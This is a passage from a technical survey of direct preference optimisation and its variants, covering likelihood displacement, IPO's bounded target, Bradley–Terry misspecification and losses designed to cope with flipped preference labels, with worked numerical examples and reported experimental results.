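A one-dimensional example shows how training can make the opposite of the intended answer more likely. Suppose "Yes" is at +1, "No" is at −1 and "Never" is at −2, and the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference W_w − W_l is +1, which points towards "Yes". If the words start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, moving the hidden state by one unit in this direction changes them to 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. The loss falls because "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never" instead of 8 times, but both words have lost probability to "Yes".

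Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each time on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. The effect could also be harmless. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

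In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the two texts being compared were similar. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

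For whole responses, their theory leads to a similarity score, H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states along the chosen and rejected responses. On two general preference data sets, the chosen responses consistently lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Like the mask for close rewards, this filter discards pairs that are too similar, but it measures similarity using the model's hidden states.

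#### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the chosen answer's probability is not always a mistake. Take the outputs A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 5, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The correct policy reduces A from 0.33 to 0.125 and B from 0.33 to 0.25, because C is better than both. In comparisons of A with B, both probabilities therefore fall. Razin and colleagues concede that displacement may often be benign, since DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models. Their refusal experiment is a hard case for the method, because the alternative to a refusal was often a harmful response.

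Later papers confirm displacement but propose different remedies. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a small model, GPT-2 Medium, in an extreme setting of 1,000 passes through 100 pairs. The average log probability of chosen responses fell from −247 to −308 while that of rejected ones fell from −259 to −437, so the gap grew from 12 to 129. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes "squeezing", in which both responses become less probable while probability concentrates on outputs that already had high probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to pairs with a weak or ambiguous signal. Its method keeps these pairs and uses them to judge whether a small perturbation is an improvement.

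Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause of displacement in the KL penalty. The penalty sums π log(π/π_ref) over all responses. Each term alone is lowest when π is 1/e of π_ref, about 37%, but the full sum is lowest at π = π_ref because the probabilities must add to one. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker penalty that covers only the responses in the data set, so probability can move to unseen responses without penalty. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best policy under this weaker penalty gives every response in the data at most 1/e of its reference probability. The proof shows that the DPO loss is compatible with this outcome, but not that training reaches it.

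Their alternative replaces log t in the margin with (log t)/t, where t = π/π_ref, so responses that have lost probability get a stronger push. After training an 8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, they report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance. But the new term peaks at t = e, so the loss starts to push a chosen response down once it is more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. That is a tight limit for a good response that the reference policy rarely produces.

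### A pair that one response always wins

If judges always prefer y_w to y_l, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, just like the order-preserving loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that β then no longer keeps the policy near the reference, because the optimum gives y_l a probability of zero whatever the value of β. A larger β slows the policy's approach to that optimum. With one logit per response, the odds of y_w over y_l eventually grow roughly as the number of training steps to the power 1/β.

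Data sets often contain unanimous labels for pairs on which people would rarely all agree. If 80% of judges would prefer y_w, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. With only one label per pair, no disagreement can appear, so every pair looks certain. Developers can limit overfitting by stopping training early, and shared parameters prevent the model from fitting every pair separately. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less exposed to this problem because its reward model never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit such data exactly, and because developers also regularise it.

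Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β))².

The difference between the log odds of the policy and those of the reference now has a finite target. If y_w wins a share p of the comparisons, the target is 1/(2β) in those comparisons and −1/(2β) in the rest. The optimum for that pair alone is the average target over all its comparisons, (2p − 1)/(2β). The DPO optimum is log(p/(1 − p))/β. The table shows both optima multiplied by β.

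| Share won by y_w | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

When one of two responses always wins, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.5, IPO gives the winning response a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, while DPO moves its probability towards 1.

DPO and IPO also have different targets. IPO maximises the average probability of beating a response from the data, minus the KL penalty. For the outputs with rewards 1, 2 and 5, compared evenly under the Bradley–Terry model, IPO gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40 at β = 1, which are much flatter than DPO's 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. Lowering IPO's β to 0.217 reproduces DPO's probabilities almost exactly, so in this example choosing between the methods mostly amounts to choosing β. They differ more when some preferences are nearly unanimous.

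A bounded target can also be too small to correct the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO ranks a pair correctly only if 1/(2β) exceeds the reference policy's log-odds for the rejected response over the chosen one. If the reference policy makes the rejected response twice as likely, β must be below 0.72. IPO does not prevent displacement either, because it too fixes only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO in their single-token experiments.

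### Biases that remain with correct labels

#### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose C beats B at odds of 5 to 2 and B beats A at 2 to 1, but C beats A at only 3 to 2 instead of 5 to 1. The ranking is perfectly consistent, yet no set of rewards fits all three odds. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the conflict by adding the log odds around the triangle:

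log(5/2) + log 2 − log(3/2) ≈ 1.20.

Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl. Differences between rewards would always add up to zero, and they prove that the average squared curl is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A larger model reduces other errors but leaves the error from a nonzero curl unchanged.

They also relate the loss to accuracy, the share of comparisons in which training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other. Accuracy falls short of the best possible predictor's by at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds that predictor's. An excess of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak unless the loss is very close to its minimum.

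*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), describes the result of training when the assumption fails. They prove that the logistic loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If rewards can reproduce the preferences and the model can represent those rewards, minimising the loss recovers the preferences on all the pairs compared. Otherwise, it gives a compromise that depends on which pairs the data contain.

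In the example with C, B and A, take β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. If the data contain comparisons of A with B and B with C, the trained policy produces A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:5. If the data instead contain comparisons of A with B and A with C, the ratio is 1:2:1.5. This second policy produces B more often than C, although judges prefer C to B by 5:2 and every label rate in the data is correct.

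Many preference data sets have only two responses per prompt, so they contain no triangles of comparisons. Rewards can therefore match the label rates exactly even if the preferences among all possible responses have a large curl. The error appears only when the model generalises to other responses.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the compromise on synthetic preferences. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no rewards fitted them exactly but the best-fitting rewards stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training on either set came close to those rewards. The average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points for the original set and 6.6 for the altered one.

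One defence of DPO is that RLHF has the same problem, because fitting a separate reward model to the same comparisons involves the same compromise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite and the policy can represent any distribution.

One of their experiments seems to exaggerate the problem. It compares four responses. The first beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the second beats one rival 99% of the time but the other two only 25% of the time. They report that DPO with β = 0.1 picked the second because of the 99% win rate. But when every pair appears equally often, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so minimising the loss ranks responses by total wins. The first response wins 75% of its comparisons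 and the second about 50%, so a fully trained DPO policy should pick the first. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain the reported result.

#### Data that fit the model too well

Preferences can fit the Bradley–Terry model and still be uninformative. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds whenever the chosen responses are drawn from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected ones independently from another, p₋. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋), the same log-ratio that noise-contrastive estimation learns. A developer can meet this condition by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, but the reward will then reflect every difference between the two models, including length and style.

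Li and colleagues trained a small reward model to score human captions of images above a language model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on a benchmark of human preferences, below chance, and when choosing among several captions it picked those that mentioned more objects not in the image. Their main method instead makes the rejected caption by editing one fact in the chosen one, such as the colour of a fence, so author, length and style mostly stay the same. Pukdee and colleagues warn that edited pairs may violate the Bradley–Terry model because the two responses are no longer independent, although the dependence was useful in this case.

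#### A policy with too few parameters

The equivalence with RLHF assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when the policy cannot. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, θ, produces them with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the second, which is the best, less likely. The preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. For β = 1, the result depends on the comparisons as follows.

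| Pairs compared | θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| First with third | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| First with second | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |

Training with DPO on comparisons between only the first and third responses makes the policy worse than it was at the start. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this, because it would maximise the average reward within the limits of the policy, so that average couldn't fall below its starting value. DPO instead fits reward differences, most closely where the data are densest.

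Language models have billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so the same conflict can arise in principle, though it is harder to say how much it matters in practice. Gopalan and colleagues add a free variable to the loss for each response in the data, with a penalty that keeps these variables from replacing the useful part of the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. It answered 39.3% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 25.4% before training. The free variables could also absorb wrong labels, so this large gain does not prove that a lack of parameters was the problem.

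#### Choosing and renewing the pairs

Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that make comparisons easy to learn from: a large gap between the true rewards and high connectivity. A large gap leaves room for error before the predicted order changes. Connectivity is the lowest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of how much the two disagree on the training comparisons to how much they disagree on the test responses. If it is near zero, two reward functions can agree on the training comparisons and still rank the test responses differently. When each item has its own free reward, connectivity is a property of the same graph Laplacian that governs the masked pair loss. They prove that, for any k, ranking accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a reward gap above k, minus a term that shrinks with more data and grows as 1/(k² × connectivity).

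They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-related data sets despite its smaller gaps, which supports the idea that connectivity matters. The evidence is thin, though, because UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on prompts like its own, and HH-RLHF had slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite being better on both properties.

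Models with similar overall accuracy can learn different things from their training pairs. Li and colleagues split their edited captions in half by whether an image-matching model could detect the edit. Reward models trained on the two halves had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 percentage points at judging hallucinations.

Developers can also collect new comparisons from the policy as it changes. In the example with "No" and "Never", new samples would soon include "Yes", and judges could then label it as worse, which is not possible with a fixed data set. Some theoretical results support this approach. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that IPO with continually updated comparisons finds a Nash equilibrium through self-play, in which the policy competes against itself for the judges' preference. The paper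 also gives an online method for preference learning under constraints, with guarantees that do not require the initial data to cover all the relevant responses.

Sampling from the policy once, before training, is not enough. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, both models trained on pairs of their own responses and still became much less likely to refuse. However, Li and colleagues ran one round of DPO on a captioning model's own outputs, labelled by automatic checks, and reduced hallucinations by 3 to 6 points on a standard measure. The results probably differ because the captioning labels marked factual errors, whereas most of the refusal pairs contained two acceptable responses.

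## Preference losses that allow for flipped labels

DPO treats every recorded preference as correct. Annotators get tired, misread instructions or click the wrong button, so some labels in any large data set are reversed. Several later losses allow for this, either by correcting for an assumed flip rate or by giving doubtful labels less influence. All of them have difficulty distinguishing these mistakes from honest disagreement between people when each pair has only one label.

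### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. This does not mean that 39% of the labels are wrong, because the four annotators would disagree on 39% of pairs if each had just under a 12% chance of voting against the more popular response.

Other estimates vary widely. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% to 40% of pairs are usually mislabelled, citing earlier work. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable labelling errors, on five public data sets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The last two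 figures probably overstate the flip rate, because Pan and colleagues work with labels for single responses, and a good response can lose to a better one without a labelling error.

Labels can look just as noisy when none have been flipped. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model differed from their noiseless versions. In each of these cases, the item with the lower reward won by chance, and the label recorded that result correctly.

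*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement due to inattention or unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience as signal. The two are hard to tell apart. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the responses and found that long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement and re-reading with agreement, but these associations don't show whether a particular label is wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency varied continuously between annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, so removing a few careless people would probably not solve the problem either.

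### A fixed flip rate

The simplest model reverses each label with the same probability ε, whatever the pair. If judges prefer the first of two responses with probability p, the recorded labels favour it with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If the first response is preferred with probability p = 0.9 and labels flip with probability ε = 0.2, the recorded labels favour it with probability q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With enough labels, DPO fits a margin of log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05 instead of the correct log 9 ≈ 2.20. The margin keeps the correct sign, as it does for any ε below one half, but the policy moves much less than it should. With β = 0.5, the odds of the first response should rise 81-fold but rise only 8-fold. Halving β would roughly compensate on this pair but overshoot on closer ones, because flips shrink their margins by a smaller factor. For p = 0.6, the margin falls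 only from 0.41 to 0.24.

In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing, a common treatment for overconfident classifiers. The recorded winner gets a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. Writing ℓ(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m), the new loss is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m).

On the labels in the example, the smoothed loss is lowest at σ(m) = 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, a margin of 0.59. Smoothing has the same effect on the optimum as flipping the labels a second time, so it moves the fit further from 2.20. It does limit overconfidence, because with one label per pair the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

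### Undoing the flips on average

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, constructed a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To find it, try a combination aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m), where m is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. A flip swaps the two terms, so for a clean label with margin m the average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] ℓ(m) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] ℓ(−m).

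The first bracket must equal 1 and the second 0. Solving for a and b gives the robust DPO loss:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

For ε = 0.2 this is (4/3)ℓ(m) − (1/3)ℓ(−m). In the example, 74% of labels favour the first response, so the total weight on its side is 0.74 × 4/3 − 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.9, and the weight on the other side is 0.1. These are the proportions for clean labels, so the best margin is again 2.20.

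Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, conservative DPO adds εm to the ordinary loss, which penalises large margins. Robust DPO instead subtracts εm/(1 − 2ε), which rewards them.

The correction makes the loss noisier. For a given clean label, random flips give it a variance of

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)²,

which is 0.44m² at ε = 0.2, 6m² at ε = 0.4 and 25m² at ε = 0.45. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε, as long as the margins are bounded. But leaving out the division shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so training needs just as many labels.

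The linear term also means that the loss on a single label has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2, each unit of extra margin reduces it by at least 1/3, even if the label is wrong. When a pair has many labels, their combined loss has a lower bound if the share favouring each response lies between ε and 1 − ε. With ten labels in the example, nine or ten favour the first response 22% of the time, and the loss then falls without limit as the margin grows. Most preference data sets have one label per pair, so a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately can keep lowering the loss by memorising labels, including flipped ones. Shared parameters and early stopping limit this in practice.

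#### A bounded alternative

Another loss has the same optimum without the missing floor. It is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded label under the flip model:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

In the example, this loss is lowest when the bracket equals 0.74, which again means σ(m) = 0.9. Its optimum is correct, but its average differs from the clean DPO loss, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected it as biased. Wang and colleagues derived the same loss, up to a constant, and named it unbiased DPO (UDPO). At ε = 0.2, it stays between 0.22 and 1.61 for any label.

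The losses respond very differently to labels that are improbable under the model. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the recorded label at ε = 0.2.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
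| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |

UDPO gives almost no weight to a label that the model assigns a probability near zero. This protects a good model from flipped labels, but it also makes a confidently wrong model hard to correct.

#### The error bound

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound how far the average reward of the robust DPO policy falls short of the optimal policy's. For n labels and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d fixed features, apart from normalisation, the shortfall is at most of order

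√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

Here κ is large if the reference policy rarely varies some feature that another policy might rely on. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible margins. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that every label flips independently at the same known rate. The parameters must be bounded, which also stops the loss from falling without limit, and the sampled responses must vary in every direction of the feature space. A language model satisfies the linear assumption if training changes only its last layer. If its features also change, the general bound has an extra term that does not vanish with more data.

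By this bound, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs without flips. This factor is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. For a single pair, this factor is exact when judges are evenly split. In the example with p = 0.9, the factor at ε = 0.2 is 5.9 rather than 2.8, because clean labels vary less when judges mostly agree.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and tested the effect of randomly flipping 40% of the preference labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for DPO on the flipped labels and 0.83 for conservative DPO. The task suited robust DPO's correction because they had kept only pairs with a clear reward gap and labelled them with a fixed scorer. One response was therefore always truly better, and a large margin in its favour was never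 a mistake.

### Choosing the flip rate

All these corrections need a value for ε, but the labels on one pair are not enough to determine it. A share of 0.74 fits p = 0.9 with ε = 0.2, p = 0.8 with ε = 0.1, and p = 0.74 with no flips.

Comparing several responses helps detect flipped labels if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose outputs A, B and C have R = 1, 2 and 5, and the Bradley–Terry reward is log R, so that the true odds are 2.5 for C over B and 2 for B over A. With a flip probability of ε = 0.1, the odds in the labels become 2.04 and 1.73. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their product should equal the odds for C over A, but the product is 3.53 and the odds in the labels are 3.29. Flips therefore make the three odds slightly inconsistent. However, preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model also cause inconsistencies, and most data sets don't include all three comparisons among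 any three responses.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as a setting to tune. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons of dialogue responses, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best held-out accuracy with 0.1. Random flips in the held-out labels do not invalidate this test, because they move every model's accuracy towards 50% by the same factor. But accuracy depends only on which of the two responses the model ranks higher, and ε mainly affects the size of the margin, so the test isn't very sensitive to ε.

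A wrong value of ε can greatly distort the margin. In the example, assuming ε = 0.1 gives a margin of 1.39 and assuming 0.25 gives 3.89. At 0.26 or more, there is no finite optimum and the policy moves towards certainty. Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO tolerates any overestimate of ε below one half, and present this as a practical advantage. Their proof assumes that the better response truly wins every time, which makes an infinite margin correct, so it does not cover a preference held by 90% of judges. Their extension to flip rates that differ between pairs makes the same assumption and uses a single ε at least as high as the largest rate.

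### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or confusing pairs than on easy ones. These mistakes do not change which item in a pair is preferred more often, as long as the error rate for that pair is below one half and is the same whichever item is truly preferred.

The learned order can reverse if the flip rate depends on which response is better. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows for a separate flip rate in each direction. Suppose annotators record the longer response as the winner in 35% of cases where they should have chosen the shorter one, and make the opposite mistake in 5% of cases where they should have chosen the longer one. If 60% of judges truly prefer the shorter response, the labels favour it with probability 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.41. Training then learns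 the wrong order, although both flip rates are below one half.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed flipping-aware DPO, which uses the flip likelihood with a separate ε for every pair. A logistic regression predicts each ε from the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the policy and their DPO scores. Training first fits this regression, then alternates between updating it and updating the policy. If the predicted ε exceeds one half, the loss pushes the policy against the recorded label.

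For each quantity, the regression uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them, neither of which changes when the responses are swapped. The flip model can therefore learn that pairs of very unequal length often have wrong labels, but it cannot learn that the labels favour the longer response, as they do in the example above.

Xu and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's preferences are accurate. Neither result shows that training will make the flip probabilities and the policy's preferences accurate if both start out inaccurate.

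#### Win rates with added flips

The table gives percentage win rates over the model before preference training, with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels deliberately flipped. Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random. Xu and colleagues generated a flip probability for each pair from its features and reversed every pair whose probability exceeded a threshold. Dr. DPO is a reweighting method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

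| Loss | HH, random flips | TL;DR, random flips | UltraFeedback, feature-based flips | HH_Golden, feature-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | 67.0 / 56.4 / 64.4 | 87.0 / 30.0 / 26.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 | 66.7 / 66.1 / 67.1 | 88.4 / 62.3 / 49.1 |
| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 | – | – |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 | 65.6 / 54.9 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 53.6 / 54.1 |
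| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 | – | – |
| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 | – | – |
| Flipping-aware DPO | – | – | 66.9 / 66.9 / 69.8 | 88.7 / 82.9 / 78.6 |

The random-flip columns come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the others from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with different judges, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

Robust DPO performs well when labels are flipped at random, as it assumes. It does worse than both conservative DPO and plain DPO on UltraFeedback when the flips are feature-based, at both flip rates.

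UDPO has the highest or nearly the highest score in most of the random-flip settings, but the source of its advantage over DPO is unclear. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it is already 14 points ahead without added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to errors in the original labels, but IPO, which makes no allowance for flips, is also 14 points ahead of DPO there. Both losses limit either the influence of hard-to-fit labels on training or the growth of the margin, which could help with clean labels too. IPO's score on HH even rises by 3.7 points when 20% of the labels are flipped, so small gaps in the table mean little.

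Win rates can also be a poor measure of what a model has learned from its labels. With 40% feature-based flips on UltraFeedback, DPO won 64% of its comparisons but ranked 52% of clean test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. Flipping-aware DPO ranked 71% correctly, while the best of the other methods ranked 54% correctly.

However, the feature-based flips were unusually easy to learn because they followed a fixed rule that flipped every pair above the threshold and no pair below it. Xu and colleagues gave the fitted flip model only the length features to create some mismatch with that rule, but both were logistic models of the same family of features. On UltraFeedback, flipping-aware DPO was more accurate with 40% flips than with 10%, probably because more flips made the rule easier to detect.

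### Dropping and down-weighting labels

A method can look for individual wrong labels instead of correcting the average. In the running example, 26% of labels go to the less popular response. Flips account for 18 of these 26 points, and the other 8 are honest votes by judges who prefer that response. If a method removed every label that contradicts the majority, 31% of the removed labels would be honest votes. On a closer pair, with p = 0.7, that share would be 63%. In both cases, the remaining labels would be unanimous, so the pair's DPO margin would grow without limit.

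Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well any method can do. Suppose a detector knows the true margin m exactly and sees one label, which is equally likely to be flipped or not. Its chance of misjudging the label is at least

1 / (1 + e^|m|),

or 10% when m = 2.20. Finding every flip among n labels requires margins of about log n. For 10,000 labels that is 9.2, which corresponds to a preference held by 99.99% of judges.

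Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each label. A label with reliability 1 counts as in DPO, one with 0.5 has no effect, and one with 0 counts in reverse. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit and repeatedly lowers the reliability of labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. Luo and colleagues prove that in a simple linear model it finds the right direction of preference even if a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof requires true margins to grow faster than log n, which makes honest votes for the less popular response vanishingly rare. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate grew, and it exceeded that of DPO on clean labels. Removing the added flips alone could not be expected to beat clean training, so RW-DPO must also change training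 in some other way, perhaps by discounting labels that were doubtful before the flips were added.

#### Distributionally robust weights

Dr. DPO requires no estimate of ε. Its loss is

−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a new setting. The gradient multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by a weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), so a label counts for more if the model already agrees with it. At β′ = 1, a label to which the model gives probability 0.9 has nine times the weight of one at 0.1.

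Dr. DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among many possible reweightings of its data. Wu and colleagues describe their method in those terms, but their formula uses the reweighting that maximises the log-likelihood, which is the most favourable case. Training for the worst case would put more weight on badly fitted labels, including the flipped ones.

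With many labels per pair and a policy that can fit each pair separately, the loss is minimised when the margin equals DPO's margin divided by 1 − 1/β′, provided β′ > 1. Setting β′ = 2 therefore doubles every margin, as halving β in ordinary DPO would. In the example, the margin rises from 1.05 to 2.09, which is close to the correct 2.20 only because of the numbers chosen. If β′ is 1 or below, minimising the loss makes the policy treat even a slight majority preference as certain.

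With one label per pair, the weights may matter more than this optimum. Wu and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels at random and found that lowering β did not restore DPO's performance to the level it reached with clean labels. Dr. DPO also has the best score in the table above for TL;DR with 40% random flips, nearly six points ahead of UDPO. Dr. DPO's weights depend only on how well the model fits a label, so an honest but unusual preference loses influence just as a mistake does.

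#### Selective matching

Pan and colleagues also judge a label by its neighbours. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on scores for single responses. It measures the mismatch between each label and each of the model's predictions by combining the distance in meaning between the two texts with the difference between the label and the prediction. It then matches a chosen share κ of the labels so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, a problem known as partial optimal transport, and leaves the rest out of the loss. A label stays unmatched if it contradicts the predictions for similar texts. They got the best results with κ near one minus the flip rate, so the method still needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

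With added label flips, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.083 on clean HelpSteer test data, compared with 0.063 for SelectiveRM. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.089 and 0.057. A version of SelectiveRM that ignored meaning and compared only labels with predictions had errors of 0.065 on HelpSteer and 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so most of the improvement came from dropping labels that fit the predictions badly.

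The method relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones, which fails for exceptions. For example, the same dosage advice may be safe for an adult and dangerous for an infant, although the two conversations are almost identical. If the data contain many examples about adults and few about infants, the correct low score for the advice about the infant looks like an error.

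### Learning from the strength of a preference

A close vote can also help estimate the size of the reward gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by a signal of preference strength, such as how many annotators agreed. It then trains a reward model so that its reward gaps follow the same order, with larger gaps for stronger preferences.

Take two comparisons. Four annotators agree on the first and split three to one on the second. If s₁ and s₂ are the reward gaps in favour of the winners, the model gives this ranking the probability

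e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

Training maximises this probability. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which must come last, so the loss favours positive gaps as well as s₁ > s₂. With one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability.

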